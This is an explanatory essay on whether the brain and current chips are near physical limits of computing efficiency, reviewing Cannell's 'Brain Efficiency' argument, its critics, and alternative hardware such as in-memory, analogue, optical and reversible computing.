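Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has brought the brain close to the practical limits of efficiency. A reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt (0.16 aJ), some 50 times Landauer's bound. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy when a bit passes. This model predicts about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, or 10 fJ at very low voltage, which is close to what chip wires use.

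Applied to the brain, the model gives up to 1 watt for signalling along its wiring and a similar amount for its synapses. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, which would put it within about a factor of ten of the limit. He puts graphics chips within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits. If so, building AGI as efficient as a brain would use up most of the possible improvement in hardware, leaving little room for a sudden leap afterwards. Cannell later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who had estimated that the brain was about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows.

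A LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics requires a computer to lose only kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit, however reliable the bit is, because a machine could recover the rest of the energy that held it in place. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could then take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue model. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

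Cannell answered that the essay concerned only conventional computers, which lose all the energy stored in each bit, and agreed to say so more consistently. The essay's critics thought this restriction mattered a great deal, because a limit set by thermodynamics would apply to any future inventor, including an AI, while an engineering limit might not.

Steven Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* challenges the model of wires. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much easier. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose nearly a million times more energy than necessary. Engineers could in principle avoid this waste with tiny voltage converters or switches that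 work at a millivolt. Byrnes thinks the physics is sound but does not expect such devices in commercial chips soon.

An entry in a prize contest about the essay gave a counterexample to Cannell's bound. By its figures, a 100-metre coaxial cable can lose as little as 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the supposed minimum of 10 fJ. Cannell replied that such a cable is far thicker than a chip's wires and that designers have to trade size against energy, but also regretted calling the limit "fundamental".

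Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil were among the four winners. The judge, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk on Cannell's views. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* records that he became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. However, he judged as a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

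The critics were right about thermodynamics, but Cannell's narrower claim about conventional chips holds up fairly well. A limit 10 to 100 times beyond graphics chips is not far from the 207-fold estimate that Erdil himself helped produce. Much may still be left to gain after AGI, because the first AGI need not be as efficient as a brain. Cannell expects better software and brain-like hardware to cut each agent's power use from 1 kilowatt at first to about 10 watts eventually. That would be a hundredfold gain after AGI, much as the deferral argument predicts.

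### Computing inside memory

Several kinds of hardware fall outside the 2023 estimate. The one closest to production puts small processors inside memory chips, so that data travels micrometres instead of centimetres. By Cannell's figures, reading all the connections of a brain-sized network from ordinary memory takes about 3 kilojoules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. The brain avoids this energy use because each synapse both stores and applies a connection's strength.

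Lee and Bruck calculate that computing next to the data could cut energy use more than 30-fold where moving a bit takes 1,000 times as much energy as operating on it. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer. UPMEM reported that its in-memory chips cut the energy of a 64-bit operation from 3,010 to 170 picojoules. In a 2023 evaluation, however, UPMEM's hardware used 11 to 20% less energy on some database operations but 58% more on others.

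Language models may benefit more than databases, but large batches already spread the energy used to read a model's weights over many users. The biggest savings would probably come from long conversations, where each user has a separate cache. Programmers lack standard tools for dividing work among thousands of small processors, and stacking logic with memory makes cooling harder. Patel and Singh consider this approach the most promising near-term route when used alongside ordinary AI chips.

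### Analogue circuits

An analogue circuit can multiply without switching thousands of transistors. It stores a weight as an electrical conductance and represents an input as a voltage. The resulting current is the product of the two, and currents from many such cells add up on a shared wire. Mamaluy and colleagues discuss a cell of two transistors and one capacitor that could bring the energy per operation to between 1 and 100 fJ. That figure covers only the device, not the energy needed to convert its output into digital numbers.

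Precision is the main difficulty for analogue hardware, because reducing the effect of random noise requires more electrons to carry the signal. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many electrons. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 electrons, which at 0.1 electronvolts each is 1.6 fJ, about twice the central estimate of the limit for a digital 8-bit operation. At 4 bits, the same rule gives about 400 electrons and 0.006 fJ, or 1/30 of the 4-bit digital limit. Analogue hardware therefore looks most useful for models that can run on very low-precision numbers.

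Manufacturers would also need transistors that respond in exact proportion to their input, hold their charge and vary little from one to the next. Digital chips need these properties less. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes going further, with specialised chips that use physical effects designers normally suppress. Many existing brain-inspired chips use digital circuits, so they face the same device limits as other digital chips. They save energy by staying idle when nothing changes, which helps little with the dense arithmetic of training.

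### Optical links

Optical parts are too large to replace most of the wires on a chip. Cannell's essay cites an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit. A chip wire uses 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimetre, so it would have to be 5 centimetres long, more than the width of a chip, to use as much energy as the link. Byrnes agrees and knows of no plan for replacing even 90% of the wire length on chips with optical links.

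Light is better used for links between chips, but the direct saving is limited because the copper links in the earlier example use 72 watts, only about 3% of Rubin's reported power. Optical links would help more by letting designers spread hot chips out. Some companies also want to do arithmetic with light, but Patel and Singh judge that neither optical nor brain-inspired processors are ready for production at the scale of frontier models.

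### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only one of these routes that could in principle get below Landauer's bound, because it avoids erasing information. Its circuits keep enough of their inputs and intermediate results to run backwards. They also recover the energy stored in their wires. An ordinary chip connects a wire to its full voltage at once and loses ½CV² as heat. Raising the voltage gradually loses less:

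**energy lost ≈ CV² × RC ÷ charging time**

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance of the circuit. If the charging time is 10 times RC, the loss is a fifth of the ordinary one. At 100 times RC it is a fiftieth.

Designers would have to redesign the chip's circuits from the bottom up to make signals arrive in step throughout it. For this reason, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left the approach out of their estimate. Cannell described the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

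Reversible chips would also be slow. If a chip ran at a tenth of the speed to save energy, an operator would need ten of them to do the same work. At Colossus 2's prices, eliminating the entire electricity bill would save only enough to buy about 8% more equipment. Reversible computing would therefore make economic sense only if chips became very cheap, or if an operator had plenty of chips and no way to get more power.
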